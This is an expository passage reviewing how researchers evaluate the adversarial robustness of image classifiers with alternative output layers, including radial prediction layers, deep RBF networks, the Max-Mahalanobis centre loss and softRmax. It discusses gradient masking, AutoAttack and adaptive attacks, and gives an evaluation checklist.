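The absence of warning signs proves even less. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. It studies defences that add random noise inside the network, and argues that the signs do not cover every form of obfuscation. In the two-prototype example with the distance loss, FGSM and BIM moved the point (1.2, −0.1) to the same wrong place, so comparing a one-step attack with a many-step attack would not have revealed the problem.

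### Why the original tests fell short

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Some of the original tests used weak attacks. The test of stochastic activation pruning, which switches off hidden units at random, used only a single gradient step. Each gradient came from one random version of the network and did not represent the others. Averaging gradients over several versions and taking many steps reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

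Thermometer encoding, another defence, represents each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, which prevents an attacker from using the ordinary gradient. In the original results, an adversarially trained network with this encoding had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. This was already a sign that the white-box attack was too weak, and a better one reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave higher accuracy than that, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

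Other developers had dismissed stronger attacks as too slow or too difficult to compute. Athalye and colleagues answer that a defence is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

Evaluation practice had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen more defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr's group substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Two of these defences changed the output layer, one with class prototypes and the other with output codes.

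Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without asking whether it suited their own defence. Others had chosen a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded. One defence trained a separate detector for each class, and its developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once. This wasted most of the attack's budget, because the attacker needed to fool only one detector. Targeting one wrong class at a time reduced one version's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, and another's from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive, because its design was simple and its developers seemed to have done everything right.

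They traced another failure to a missing sign function. In that defence's evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit difference, a gap that is normally a few percentage points. The code stepped along the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient of a confident network can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so many steps hardly moved the image.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of attacks can establish robustness, since someone can always build a weak defence that stops a given attack. For a new output layer, an adaptive evaluation starts from the rule that selects the class. The tester works out what would make that rule select a wrong class, writes the simplest loss that measures progress towards it, and adds complexity only if that fails. The tester can also remove one component at a time to see which ones contribute to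 robustness. If a network stays robust after softmax on the same scores replaces the new output function, that function was not the cause.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can run the altered image through the model and check the label. If an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

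Certified methods prove, for particular images, that no change within the budget alters the label. The share of such images is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it can be close to the upper bound that attacks give. For one MNIST model trained with certification in mind, the proven accuracy was 93.32%, and accuracy under Croce and Hein's attacks at a budget of 0.3 was 93.96%. If both figures refer to the full test set of 10,000 images, only 64 images were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked.

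Certification is often impractical for networks not designed for it, so most comparisons of output layers have only an upper bound on each layer's robust accuracy. If the new layer scores 40% under attack and softmax scores 30%, a better attack could still reverse the order. Proving that the new layer is more robust would require its lower bound to exceed softmax's upper bound, and that proof would apply only to the test images, not to new ones.

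### The standard suite

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which runs with fixed settings. Two use Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the targeted DLR loss. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label, and Square Attack uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the classifier mislabel it.

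Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, on 49 models from published defences, none of which had random components. Accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13. No single attack was the strongest on every model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the strongest attack did on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with DLR.

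AutoAttack was still the usual choice in 2025 and 2026. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark for modern networks, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard uses it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports its results on 1,024 validation images at several budgets.

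AutoAttack's creators proposed it as a minimum test. On two of the four defences that Tramèr and colleagues also studied, it succeeded only partially, while their own attacks succeeded completely. RobustBench allows for such cases by listing the best known accuracy of each model next to the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). SABRE's developers claimed robustness to adaptive attacks because AutoAttack did no better than PGD. Carlini objects that an attack with fixed settings is not adaptive, since nobody has fitted it to the defence.

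More recent criticism concerns how researchers run these tools. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a framework for testing the attacks themselves, and warns against relying on ready-made implementations without validating them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cautions that robustness figures depend heavily on attack settings and details of the code. One such detail for a new output layer is which scores researchers pass to AutoAttack, because it assumes that the largest score marks the predicted class.

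Some recent work still relies mainly on FGSM. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked AI agents to audit models that predict patient outcomes. The audit used FGSM as its primary gradient-based robustness test and also included a simplified label-only attack. The hardened models had been trained on FGSM examples, and Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for training and testing is likely to overestimate robustness. They add that FGSM's inventors proposed it to demonstrate the linearity of networks and never meant it as a strong test.

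### A short checklist

- State the budget, the pixel scale and what the attacker knows, and report clean accuracy.
- Count the correctly classified images whose gradient is exactly zero.
- Run PGD from at least ten random starts, and double the steps until accuracy stops falling.
- Repeat PGD with the logit difference, using the scores that decide the class.
- Transfer examples from a softmax network with the same hidden layers.
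- Run an attack that uses no gradients, and compare it with random noise.
- Extend the budget until accuracy falls to chance or below.
- Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
- Look for the warning signs, and repair the attack if any appear.
- Run AutoAttack as a minimum, then design an attack for this particular output layer.
- Put the softmax baseline through the same tests, and publish the code and trained models.

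## Output layers that measure distance to a class prototype

### The radial basis function network of 2014

The paper that introduced FGSM also tested a classifier based on distance. In the shallow radial basis function (RBF) network of Goodfellow and colleagues, each digit has a template $\mu$, which is a point in the same 784-dimensional space as the images. The probability that an image $x$ shows the digit depends on where $x$ lies relative to the template:

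$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x-\mu)^\top \beta\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

The formula contains no minus sign, so the matrix $\beta$ must make the exponent negative for every image except the template. Otherwise the "probability" would exceed 1. With a suitable $\beta$, the probability equals 1 at the template and falls towards zero in every direction, whereas a linear score keeps growing as an image moves in the direction of the classifier's weights.

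The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST test images under FGSM at a budget of 0.25. Its average confidence was only 1.2% on these mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The shallow softmax classifier misclassified nearly all of the test images under attack, with much higher confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence when an attack fools them.

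This immunity applies only to the network's confidence. The network still gave the wrong digit for more than half the images, and low confidence doesn't help a system that acts on every prediction. The paper also doesn't give the network's error rate on clean images, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes FGSM caused.

Low confidence in mistakes helps if the system can refuse to answer. Suppose it rejects every image for which no digit gets a probability of at least 10%. Since the average confidence in mistakes is 1.2%, at most 12% of the mistakes can reach that threshold, so the system would reject at least 88% of them. It would also reject some clean digits. The usual form of FGSM doesn't aim for a confident mistake, but an attacker who knew about the threshold would move the image towards the template of a particular wrong digit. Goodfellow and colleagues report no such attack on this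 network.

On the Gaussian noise images described earlier, the RBF network never assigned any digit a probability above 0.5, while a shallow softmax classifier did so for 59.8% of them. This follows from the RBF network's design, because each noise pixel has a mean square of 1, which puts a noise image at a squared distance of at least 784, on average, from any template. FGSM at 0.25 moves a digit by a squared distance of at most 49. A network can therefore correctly assign low probabilities to noise and still have adversarial examples close to real digits.

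The RBF network has no hidden layers and handles ordinary variation in handwriting poorly, since moving or rotating a digit changes its distance from the template. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions, but every model that responded weakly enough to distant inputs to resist the attack also had a high error rate on its training images. They saw a conflict between making a model nearly linear, so that it is easy to train, and making it resist perturbation.

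### The radial prediction layer

Herta and Voigt avoid this difficulty by measuring distance only at the end of an ordinary deep network. The hidden layers are the usual ones, and the last matrix multiplication produces one output per class, as with softmax. The radial prediction layer then compares the output vector $o$ with a fixed prototype for each class:

$$p(y=j \mid x) = e^{-\beta d_j}, \qquad d_j = \|o - a\,e_j\|_2$$

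Here $\beta$ is a positive number that the designer chooses, and the prototype of class $j$ lies on axis $j$ at distance $a$ from the origin. Any two prototypes are therefore $\sqrt{2}\,a$ apart.

The probabilities need not sum to one. With ten classes, $a = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, an output at the origin is at distance 1 from every prototype, so each class gets a probability of $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$, and the total is 0.067. Softmax would give each class 0.1. An output exactly on a prototype gives that class a probability of 1 and each of the others 0.00085, for a total of 1.008.

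Herta and Voigt want the total never to exceed one, so that value is slightly too high. They describe a cut-off that sets a class's probability to zero beyond a certain distance, but in practice they choose $a$ and $\beta$ to make the excess negligible. With $\beta = 1$, the total at a prototype would instead be 3.19.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is $\beta d_y$. It leaves out the cut-off because otherwise an image whose output started too far from its prototype would have a zero gradient, and the output could never move closer. The loss has no term for the wrong classes and doesn't need one to keep the classes apart, since the prototypes are fixed and training can't collapse them into a single point.

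Herta and Voigt trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST for ten epochs, once with softmax and once with the radial layer, without tuning either. Clean accuracy was 0.9880 for the radial layer and 0.9878 for softmax. This is a difference of two images out of 10,000, far less than the sampling error of about ±0.2 percentage points. The radial network mostly assigned low probabilities to its wrong predictions, while the softmax network often assigned high ones.

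The layer also works in larger networks. A version of VGG, a convolutional network, reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet with a radial layer, against 74.5% in the original VGG paper. Herta and Voigt also removed dropout and enlarged the fully connected layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer. The correct class was among the network's five most likely classes 90.0% of the time, against 92.0% for the original. The paper gives the uncertainty of its accuracies as "X.Y", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

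### Judging the result under FGSM

Herta and Voigt base their claim of robustness on two MNIST curves of accuracy against epsilon. They did not test multi-step attacks, adversarial examples transferred from the softmax network, or gradient-free attacks.

They also don't specify which loss the attack increased. They write that FGSM perturbs the input in the direction that maximises "the loss" and so lowers the probability of the correct class. This most naturally means the training loss, $\beta d_y$. In the two-prototype example, an attack with this loss could push an output directly away from the decision boundary.

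With ten classes that failure becomes rare, but another remains. Suppose again that the network's outputs equal its inputs, that $a = 1$, and that each class's outputs are scattered evenly around its prototype. FGSM with the distance loss raises every wrong output that is already above zero. In 511 of 512 cases at least one of the nine wrong outputs is above zero, so the largest wrong output rises by $\epsilon$. The correct output falls by $\epsilon$ if it was below 1, but if it was above 1 it also rises by $\epsilon$, and the gap between the two stays the same. The attack would therefore fail on about half the images at any budget, however close they were to the boundary.

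A real network combines 784 pixels into ten outputs, so the proportion would be different, but the problem is the same. Training pulls each output towards its prototype, and the attack direction then depends on whatever small error remains. The better the network fits an image, the less that error has to do with any other class. The softmax gradient, by contrast, always includes terms for the wrong classes.

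The reported gain may still be real rather than an artefact. The radial loss penalises an output for overshooting its prototype, so training may have widened the margin in the way Wang and Loog describe for softRmax. But a single FGSM curve would look similar whether or not the margin had widened.

A few more tests would settle most of the question. Because the largest output always belongs to the nearest prototype, the ten outputs can serve as logits in any standard attack. The quickest test is to repeat FGSM on the trained radial network with the logit difference as the attack loss. If accuracy falls to that of the softmax network, the gain came from the original loss. If it stays higher, the next tests are PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn and adversarial examples transferred from the softmax network that Herta and Voigt already trained.

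The four attacks that Croce and Hein combined in AutoAttack can also run on this network, but they should use the outputs $o$ rather than the probabilities $e^{-\beta d}$, because the gradients of these probabilities become tiny far from a prototype. If the system rejects images whose outputs are too far from every prototype, the attack must also bring the output within the permitted distance of a wrong prototype.

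### The open-world explanation

Herta and Voigt attribute the better score to the open-world assumption, under which an input may belong to none of the known classes.

It is hard to see how the open-world property could raise accuracy under attack. The layer predicts the class of the nearest prototype, whatever the probabilities add up to, so dividing every probability by a hundred would not change the predictions or the accuracy. The property could affect accuracy directly only if the test counted rejected images separately, and the paper describes no such rule. Otherwise, any effect on accuracy has to come from training.

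For support, Herta and Voigt cite an experiment on OpenMax, an open-world output layer that Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016. OpenMax is added to a network already trained with softmax. It averages the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class to get a central point for that class, called its mean activation vector. For a new image, it uses a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to estimate whether the logits lie unusually far from these points. It adjusts the logits accordingly, adds a score for an extra "unknown" class and applies softmax to the result.

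Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, compared softmax and OpenMax on the same trained GoogLeNet. Their attack picks a target vector of logits and changes the image step by step so that its logits approach that vector. It stops when the classifier gives the wanted label, and fails if this hasn't happened after 500 steps. They used both an artificial target vector, with 100 for the wanted class and −100 for the other 999, and the wanted class's mean activation vector, which OpenMax itself uses.

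They attacked eight photographs, trying all 999 wrong classes for each. The average success rates were:

| Target vector | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial logits | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Mean activation vector | 99.4% | 99.5% |

OpenMax resists the artificial target better, probably because no real image has such logits and the layer tends to label the result "unknown". This advantage disappears when the attacker targets the mean activation vectors, the points by which OpenMax recognises each class. The altered images looked about as similar to the originals for both layers, with no statistically significant difference when the attack used these vectors. OpenMax had correctly labelled two abstract patterns and two images of pure noise "unknown" before the attack, but at least 94.7% of the attempts to turn them into a chosen known class succeeded.

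The sample is small, at eight photographs and one network, but the result is clear enough to count against Herta and Voigt's explanation, which cites it. Their claim that OpenMax is more robust to adversarial examples holds only for the attack with artificial targets. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that softmax and OpenMax are equally vulnerable to the better attack. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) also describes OpenMax as more robust than softmax but not robust to sophisticated attacks, and notes that it doesn't improve the internal representation. An output layer added after training can redraw the regions that belong to each class, but it can't move images further apart.

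### Deep RBF networks that can refuse to answer

Distance-based output layers in deep networks are older than FGSM. LeNet-5, a digit and character recogniser from 1998, compared its last hidden representation with a small black-and-white picture of each character, coded as +1s and −1s. In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) write that LeNet-5 needed several special tricks to train and that softmax soon replaced its output layer. Their version is easier to train and can reject an input.

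The network computes a distance for each class from the internal representation $h$:

$$d_k = \|A_k^\top h + b_k\|_p^p$$

The network learns a separate matrix $A_k$ and vector $b_k$ for each class, so each class's distance can be less sensitive to variation in some directions than in others. The distance is a sum of absolute values when $p = 1$, which gave the best accuracy. The network predicts the class with the smallest distance, or rejects the input if that distance exceeds a threshold.

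Unlike the radial prediction layer, this network has a training loss that also depends on the wrong classes:

$$L = d_y + \sum_{j \ne y} \max(0,\ \lambda - d_j)$$

The first term pulls an image towards the centre of its own class. The other terms push it away from the centre of each wrong class until the distance is at least $\lambda$. Without them, the learned centres could all end up close together.

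On MNIST, the network reached 99.22% accuracy without rejection, against 99.06% for a softmax network with the same hidden layers. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then set the rejection threshold to give 98% accuracy on clean images or, in a stricter version, 95%. They attacked each of the first 100 test images nine times, once for each wrong digit. The table gives the average number of successful attacks per image, out of nine. "Noise" means that they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the training images.

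| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Softmax, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| RBF at 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| RBF at 98%, noise | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| RBF at 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| RBF at 95%, noise | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Under FGSM, every RBF network looks better than softmax. Under the iterated attack, the RBF network at 98% without noise looks much worse, but the comparison didn't hold the size of the change fixed. The successful changes were larger for this network, at 0.175 per pixel (root mean square) against 0.050 for softmax. For the RBF network at 98% with noise, the successful FGSM changes averaged 0.416 per pixel, near the grey-image limit of 0.5.

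The softmax rows raise a more serious doubt. The iterated attack made an undefended network misclassify only about one digit in nine, fewer than the single-step attack did. Habib Zadeh and colleagues used the default settings of Foolbox, a software library, and these results suggest that those settings were poor. Because the attack struggles even against ordinary softmax, resisting it is little evidence that another output layer is robust.

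Habib Zadeh and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, which lower the score of the correct class. On the RBF networks, most of these attacks ended in a rejected image, because they pushed the image away from its own class without moving it towards another. The researchers count these rejections as failed attacks, which is reasonable if a refusal is harmless. But an attacker targeting a system that sorts post or reads cheques might only want it to refuse a legible digit. The softmax network could not refuse, so every attack that made it misclassify an image counted as a success.

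Better evidence comes from L-BFGS, Szegedy and colleagues' slower search for the smallest change that gives a chosen label. The changes it found averaged 0.072 per pixel for the RBF network at 98% and 0.049 for the softmax network. With noise in training, the averages were 0.116 and 0.075. The attacker therefore had to change the images about one and a half times as much to fool the RBF network, and some of the altered digits began to look like the target digit. This suggests a real but moderate gain on 100 images of an easy dataset, provided the search worked equally well on both kinds of network.

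They also tested whether adversarial examples made for the softmax network would fool the RBF networks. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the softmax network, 23.8% also fooled the 98% RBF network trained without noise, which rejected another 34.4%. The RBF network trained with noise was fooled by only 4.4% and rejected half. None of the softmax network's iterated examples fooled either RBF network, but the changes in these examples were very small, since they only had to be large enough to fool the softmax network. Transferring examples that the softmax network misclassifies with high confidence would have been a harder test.

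### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The most thoroughly tested distance-based layer is the one that Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed. They place a fixed centre $\mu_k$ for each class in the space of the internal representation $h$ and train with half the squared distance to the correct one:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|h - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

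The class centres all lie at the same distance from the origin, 10 in the main experiments, and the angles between them are as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The radial prediction layer places its prototypes on the axes, where they form the same shape around their average. For ten classes, the two designs therefore differ mainly in scale and in whether the loss squares the distance.

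Pang and colleagues argue that training with softmax spreads the images thinly through the internal representation, because it can always lower the loss by driving the logits further apart. Earlier theoretical work had found that robust learning may need many more training examples than ordinary learning. Pang and colleagues reason that if each class forms a dense cluster, the network will have enough examples near every image to learn from. However, an attacker changes an image's pixels, and a tiny change to them may move the image far away in the representation, even if it started in a dense cluster.

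On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network trained with the centre loss had a reported clean accuracy of 92.7%, against 92.9% for softmax. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, against 3.6% for softmax. An earlier method that used the same fixed centres but trained with softmax over the distances had 9.7% accuracy under this attack. The centre loss with centres at random angles had 18.4%, so both the loss and the spacing of the centres seemed to help.

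Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence for their 2020 study as an example of the many that replace the training loss. It is the nearest-prototype classifier mentioned earlier, with one logit near 0 and the rest near −200. Each logit is the negative squared distance from the image to a class centre. The ten centres have length 10 and any two are 14.9 apart, so an image exactly at its own centre has a logit for that class about 222 higher than for any other. This gap is more than twice the size at which rounding can erase the whole cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic, so the designer's choice of length is enough on its own to cause the gradient to vanish.

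As noted earlier, dividing the logits by a constant helped the attack only a little, even though it should remove the rounding problem. Part of the reason may be that all nine wrong centres are equally far from the correct one. Increasing the cross-entropy then moves the representation towards all of them at once, and so straight towards the origin. On that path, the correct class first ties with the wrong ones at the origin, 10 units away, whereas the boundary with any single wrong class is only 7.45 units away. Unlike an attack with many steps, a single-step attack can't change direction once one wrong class moves ahead of the others.

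The attack that worked was simpler. For each wrong class $t$ in turn, Tramèr and colleagues minimised the squared distance to its centre:

$$\|h - \mu_t\|_2^2$$

Minimising the distance to a wrong class's centre brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 0.5% with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. This loss is reliable because any representation less than 7.45 from a wrong centre must be nearer to that centre than to the correct one. Moving a representation 7.45 or more from the correct centre does not guarantee that it will be nearer to a wrong one. Three years earlier, Rozsa and colleagues had defeated OpenMax in much the same way, by targeting the points that the layer uses to recognise a class.

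The two papers give conflicting accounts of the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues say that Pang and colleagues did not analyse adaptive attacks and used a version of PGD that increased the cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues say they adapted the attacks by replacing cross-entropy with the centre loss. Their untargeted version increased the distance to the correct centre, which has the weakness already described. Their targeted version decreased the distance to a wrong centre, which is the loss that Tramèr and colleagues used, and accuracy was still 26.6% after 50 steps.

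The number of targets could explain the difference. Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes on every image and needed only one success. The main text of the other paper doesn't give the number of targets per image. If there was only one, and if successes against different targets were even roughly independent, trying all nine would have fooled the classifier on almost every image. The attacks may also have differed in step size or number of steps. The lower figure is the better measure of robustness, whatever the cause of the difference.

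Pang and colleagues tested for gradient masking in ways that many reviewers would accept. They ran PGD, a white-box attack, with up to 200 steps and several random starts, and found that accuracy barely changed after 50 steps. They also ran SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the model's scores at random nearby points. Accuracy under SPSA was 57% with 128 points, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192, still higher than under PGD. Because SPSA did no better than PGD, they concluded that gradient masking was not responsible for the result. But the two attacks shared a loss, which would explain the pattern equally well, because more steps and better gradient estimates don't help if following the loss moves the attack in the wrong direction.

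One of their gains was against random noise rather than an attack. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the CIFAR-10 test images, the network with the centre loss classified 69.3% correctly and the softmax network 52.0%. Neither network was trained on such noise. A tighter cluster of representations may well help against random disturbances, even though the attack brought the same design's accuracy below 0.5%.

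## Replacing the softmax function

A designer can keep one output per class and change only the function that turns those outputs into probabilities. As with the radial prediction layer, if the new function ranks the classes in the same order as softmax, any real gain in robustness must come from training.

### SoftRmax

Wang and Loog presented softRmax in 2022 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. It makes the probability of class $k$ proportional to the inverse squared distance between the output vector $z$ and the unit vector $e_k$, which has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere:

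$$p_k = \frac{1/\|z-e_k\|^2}{\sum_j 1/\|z-e_j\|^2}$$

The unit vectors are the prototypes of a radial prediction layer with $a = 1$, so softRmax predicts the same class as softmax from the same outputs.

Softmax can also be written in terms of distance, with the probability of class $k$ proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-e_k\|^2)$, a Gaussian centred on $e_k$. Wang and Loog replaced the Gaussian with an inverse-square function, modelled on the Cauchy distribution, that falls off much more slowly with distance.

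The two functions behave very differently far from the prototypes. Under softRmax, the ratio of two probabilities is

$$\frac{p_k}{p_j} = \frac{\|z\|^2 - 2z_j + 1}{\|z\|^2 - 2z_k + 1}$$

As $z$ moves away from the origin, $\|z\|^2$ grows with the square of its distance, while $z_j$ and $z_k$ grow at most in proportion to that distance. The ratio therefore approaches 1, and with $K$ classes every probability approaches $1/K$. Suppose there are ten classes, the first output is 10 and the others are 0. The squared distance is 81 to the first prototype and 101 to each of the others, so softRmax gives the first class a probability of 0.122. Softmax gives it 0.9996.

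Wang and Loog call this property conservativeness and demonstrate it on MNIST with FGSM at a budget of 100, far beyond the range of pixel values. The softmax network gave a wrong class a probability of 1 for every image, while the probabilities from softRmax stayed close to chance. But because the property limits probabilities based on the network's output rather than the image, softRmax still gives a wrong class a probability close to 1 if an attacker finds a small change to the image that brings the output close to that class's unit vector.

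*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) uses a function very similar to softRmax for another purpose. Its harmax function measures the distance from learned points and raises the inverse of that distance to a chosen power. Harmax is identical to softRmax when the power is 2 and the points are fixed at the unit vectors.

### Accuracy under FGSM and BIM

Wang and Loog expect robustness because the tail (the region far from the training data) draws gradient attacks away from the boundary and because the margin is larger.

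The networks were trained in pairs that differed only in the final function. The basic iterative method (BIM) took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Function | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | BIM, 0.1 | BIM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax | 96.80 | 48.30 | 0.41 | 53.49 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | SoftRmax | 97.78 | 75.55 | 49.30 | 69.73 | 33.94 |
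| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 80.31 | 17.62 | 13.95 | 10.39 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | SoftRmax | 80.28 | 49.93 | 41.03 | 44.25 | 18.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 61.43 | 11.23 | 6.78 | 1.94 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | SoftRmax | 61.04 | 19.31 | 11.04 | 9.06 | 2.16 |

SoftRmax has the highest accuracy under every attack and loses almost no clean accuracy. However, the attacks look weak. On the softmax network for MNIST, ten steps of BIM at a budget of 0.1 left more images correctly classified than one step did. This is a warning sign, and softRmax can't be the cause because that network is the undefended baseline. Each BIM step is a tenth of the budget, so a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps, and BIM has no spare steps to correct an early mistake.

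### Where the softRmax gradient points

The loss that Wang and Loog's attacks follow has a more specific problem. Let $d_k$ be the distance from the output to prototype $k$. The softRmax cross-entropy for the correct class $y$ is then

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{d_y^2}{d_k^2}\Big)$$

When the network fits an image well, $d_y$ is small and every other $d_k^2$ is close to 2, so with ten classes the loss is about $4.5\,d_y^2$. An attacker who increases this loss moves the output away from the correct class's prototype, in the direction of the small remaining error. The distance loss of the radial prediction layer leads to nearly the same step.

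In the earlier example with two prototypes, softRmax gives the point (1.2, −0.1) a probability of 0.981 for its correct class. The gradient of its loss is positive for the first output and negative for the second, so FGSM adds (+ε, −ε) and moves the point directly away from the boundary.

SoftRmax has one advantage over the distance loss for a tester. At a budget of 0.7, the softRmax loss is 0.19 at (1.9, −0.8), where FGSM and BIM end, and 0.91 at the adversarial example (0.5, 0.6). If a random start leads to the adversarial example, a program that keeps the run with the highest loss would therefore keep that run.

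### The average-sample test

Wang and Loog deny that gradient obfuscation explains softRmax's robustness. By gradient obfuscation, they mean an unnecessarily rough loss surface that traps attacks in local optima. They are right under that definition because the surface is smooth, but a smooth gradient can also mislead an attack.

They support the denial with a run of BIM on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy levelled off well above the softmax figure as the number of steps grew. All those steps follow the same loss, though, so they share whatever is wrong with its direction. A better test is one that Wang and Loog devised themselves and called the average-sample attack. It needs no network at all, only the average training image of each class:

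$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\text{Avg}_t - \text{Avg}_y)$$

To turn a 3 into an 8, for example, the attacker brightens each pixel that is brighter in the average 8 than in the average 3, and darkens each pixel that is darker. The change leads towards the other class, so Wang and Loog reason that it can't push an image into the tail. They compared it on MNIST with a targeted white-box attack and with the same attack transferred from a substitute network, though they don't give the budget. These are the accuracies averaged over the ten digits:

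| Attack | Softmax | SoftRmax |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, targeted | 10.9% | 52.0% |
| Transferred from a substitute | 33.4% | 62.6% |
| Average-sample | 25.0% | 47.8% |

On the softmax network, the white-box attack was the strongest for every digit. On softRmax, the average-sample attack was stronger than the white-box attack for every digit except 0 and 1. For the digit 2, the transferred attack was also stronger, reducing accuracy to 50.42%, compared with 54.00% for the white-box attack.

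Wang and Loog take this as proof that the tail protects the classifier. An attack with a fixed, unoptimised direction should be weaker than one that follows the gradient. If it is stronger, the gradient attack must have failed on some images because of the tail, and those images count as successfully defended. They add that the transferred attack was weaker than the white-box one, which is true on average but not for the digit 2. They also say that softRmax stays well ahead of softmax even under the average-sample attack.

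A critic would agree that the gradient attack failed on some images because of the tail, but would object that a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and use the class averages. The 52.0% is therefore too high as an estimate of robustness. The result is also one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

The formula for the targeted loss supports the critic's point. For a target class $t$, the loss is $\ln d_t^2 + \ln \sum_k 1/d_k^2$, and the second term is nearly $-\ln d_y^2$ when the output is close to the correct prototype. If the output lies 0.1 from the correct prototype and about 1.41 from the target, the pull towards the target has a strength of $2/d_t \approx 1.4$. The push away from the correct prototype is much stronger, at $2/d_y = 20$, so naming a target hardly affects the direction of the attack.

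To test whether softRmax's lead comes from its tail or from a larger margin, a tester can discard softRmax after training and run PGD on the logit difference, with random starts. The attack that broke the centre loss of Pang and colleagues also applies unchanged. It minimises the distance to each wrong prototype in turn. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) shows a suitable procedure on a different design, an ensemble that averages the softmax probabilities of several networks. To rule out gradient masking, it removed the softmax, attacked the logit difference and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. If such an attack reduced the accuracy of a softRmax network to that of an otherwise identical softmax network, the tail would explain the whole lead. Any remaining lead would be evidence of a larger margin.

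As evidence for a larger margin, Wang and Loog report the ratio of the output gradient's size to the gap between the two largest outputs. This ratio is lower for softRmax on all three image sets, which suggests that it takes a bigger change to the image to give a wrong class the largest output. But they measure the gradient only at the original image. If the outputs are flat there and steep a little further out, the ratio will be low even though the boundary is close.

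### The Nijmegen re-test

Loog later supervised a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in Nijmegen that repeated these experiments and added new ones. Ingendaa (2024), in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, trained new pairs of networks and obtained these accuracies, among others:

| Images and attack | Budget | Softmax | SoftRmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.3 | 82.23% | 88.41% |
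| MNIST, BIM, 10 steps | 0.3 | 43.77% | 12.21% |
| MNIST, average-sample | 0.5 | 92.73% | 82.55% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.1 | 25.57% | 59.92% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, 10 steps | 0.1 | 6.32% | 50.97% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, 50 steps | 0.1 | 0.57% | 26.28% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, white-box | 0.3 | 12.30% | 50.57% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, transferred | 0.3 | 44.09% | 41.18% |

On MNIST, FGSM and BIM rank the softmax and softRmax networks in opposite orders. SoftRmax scores six points higher than softmax under FGSM at 0.3, but more than thirty points lower under ten-step BIM. Softmax also does better under the average-sample attack, the reverse of the original finding.

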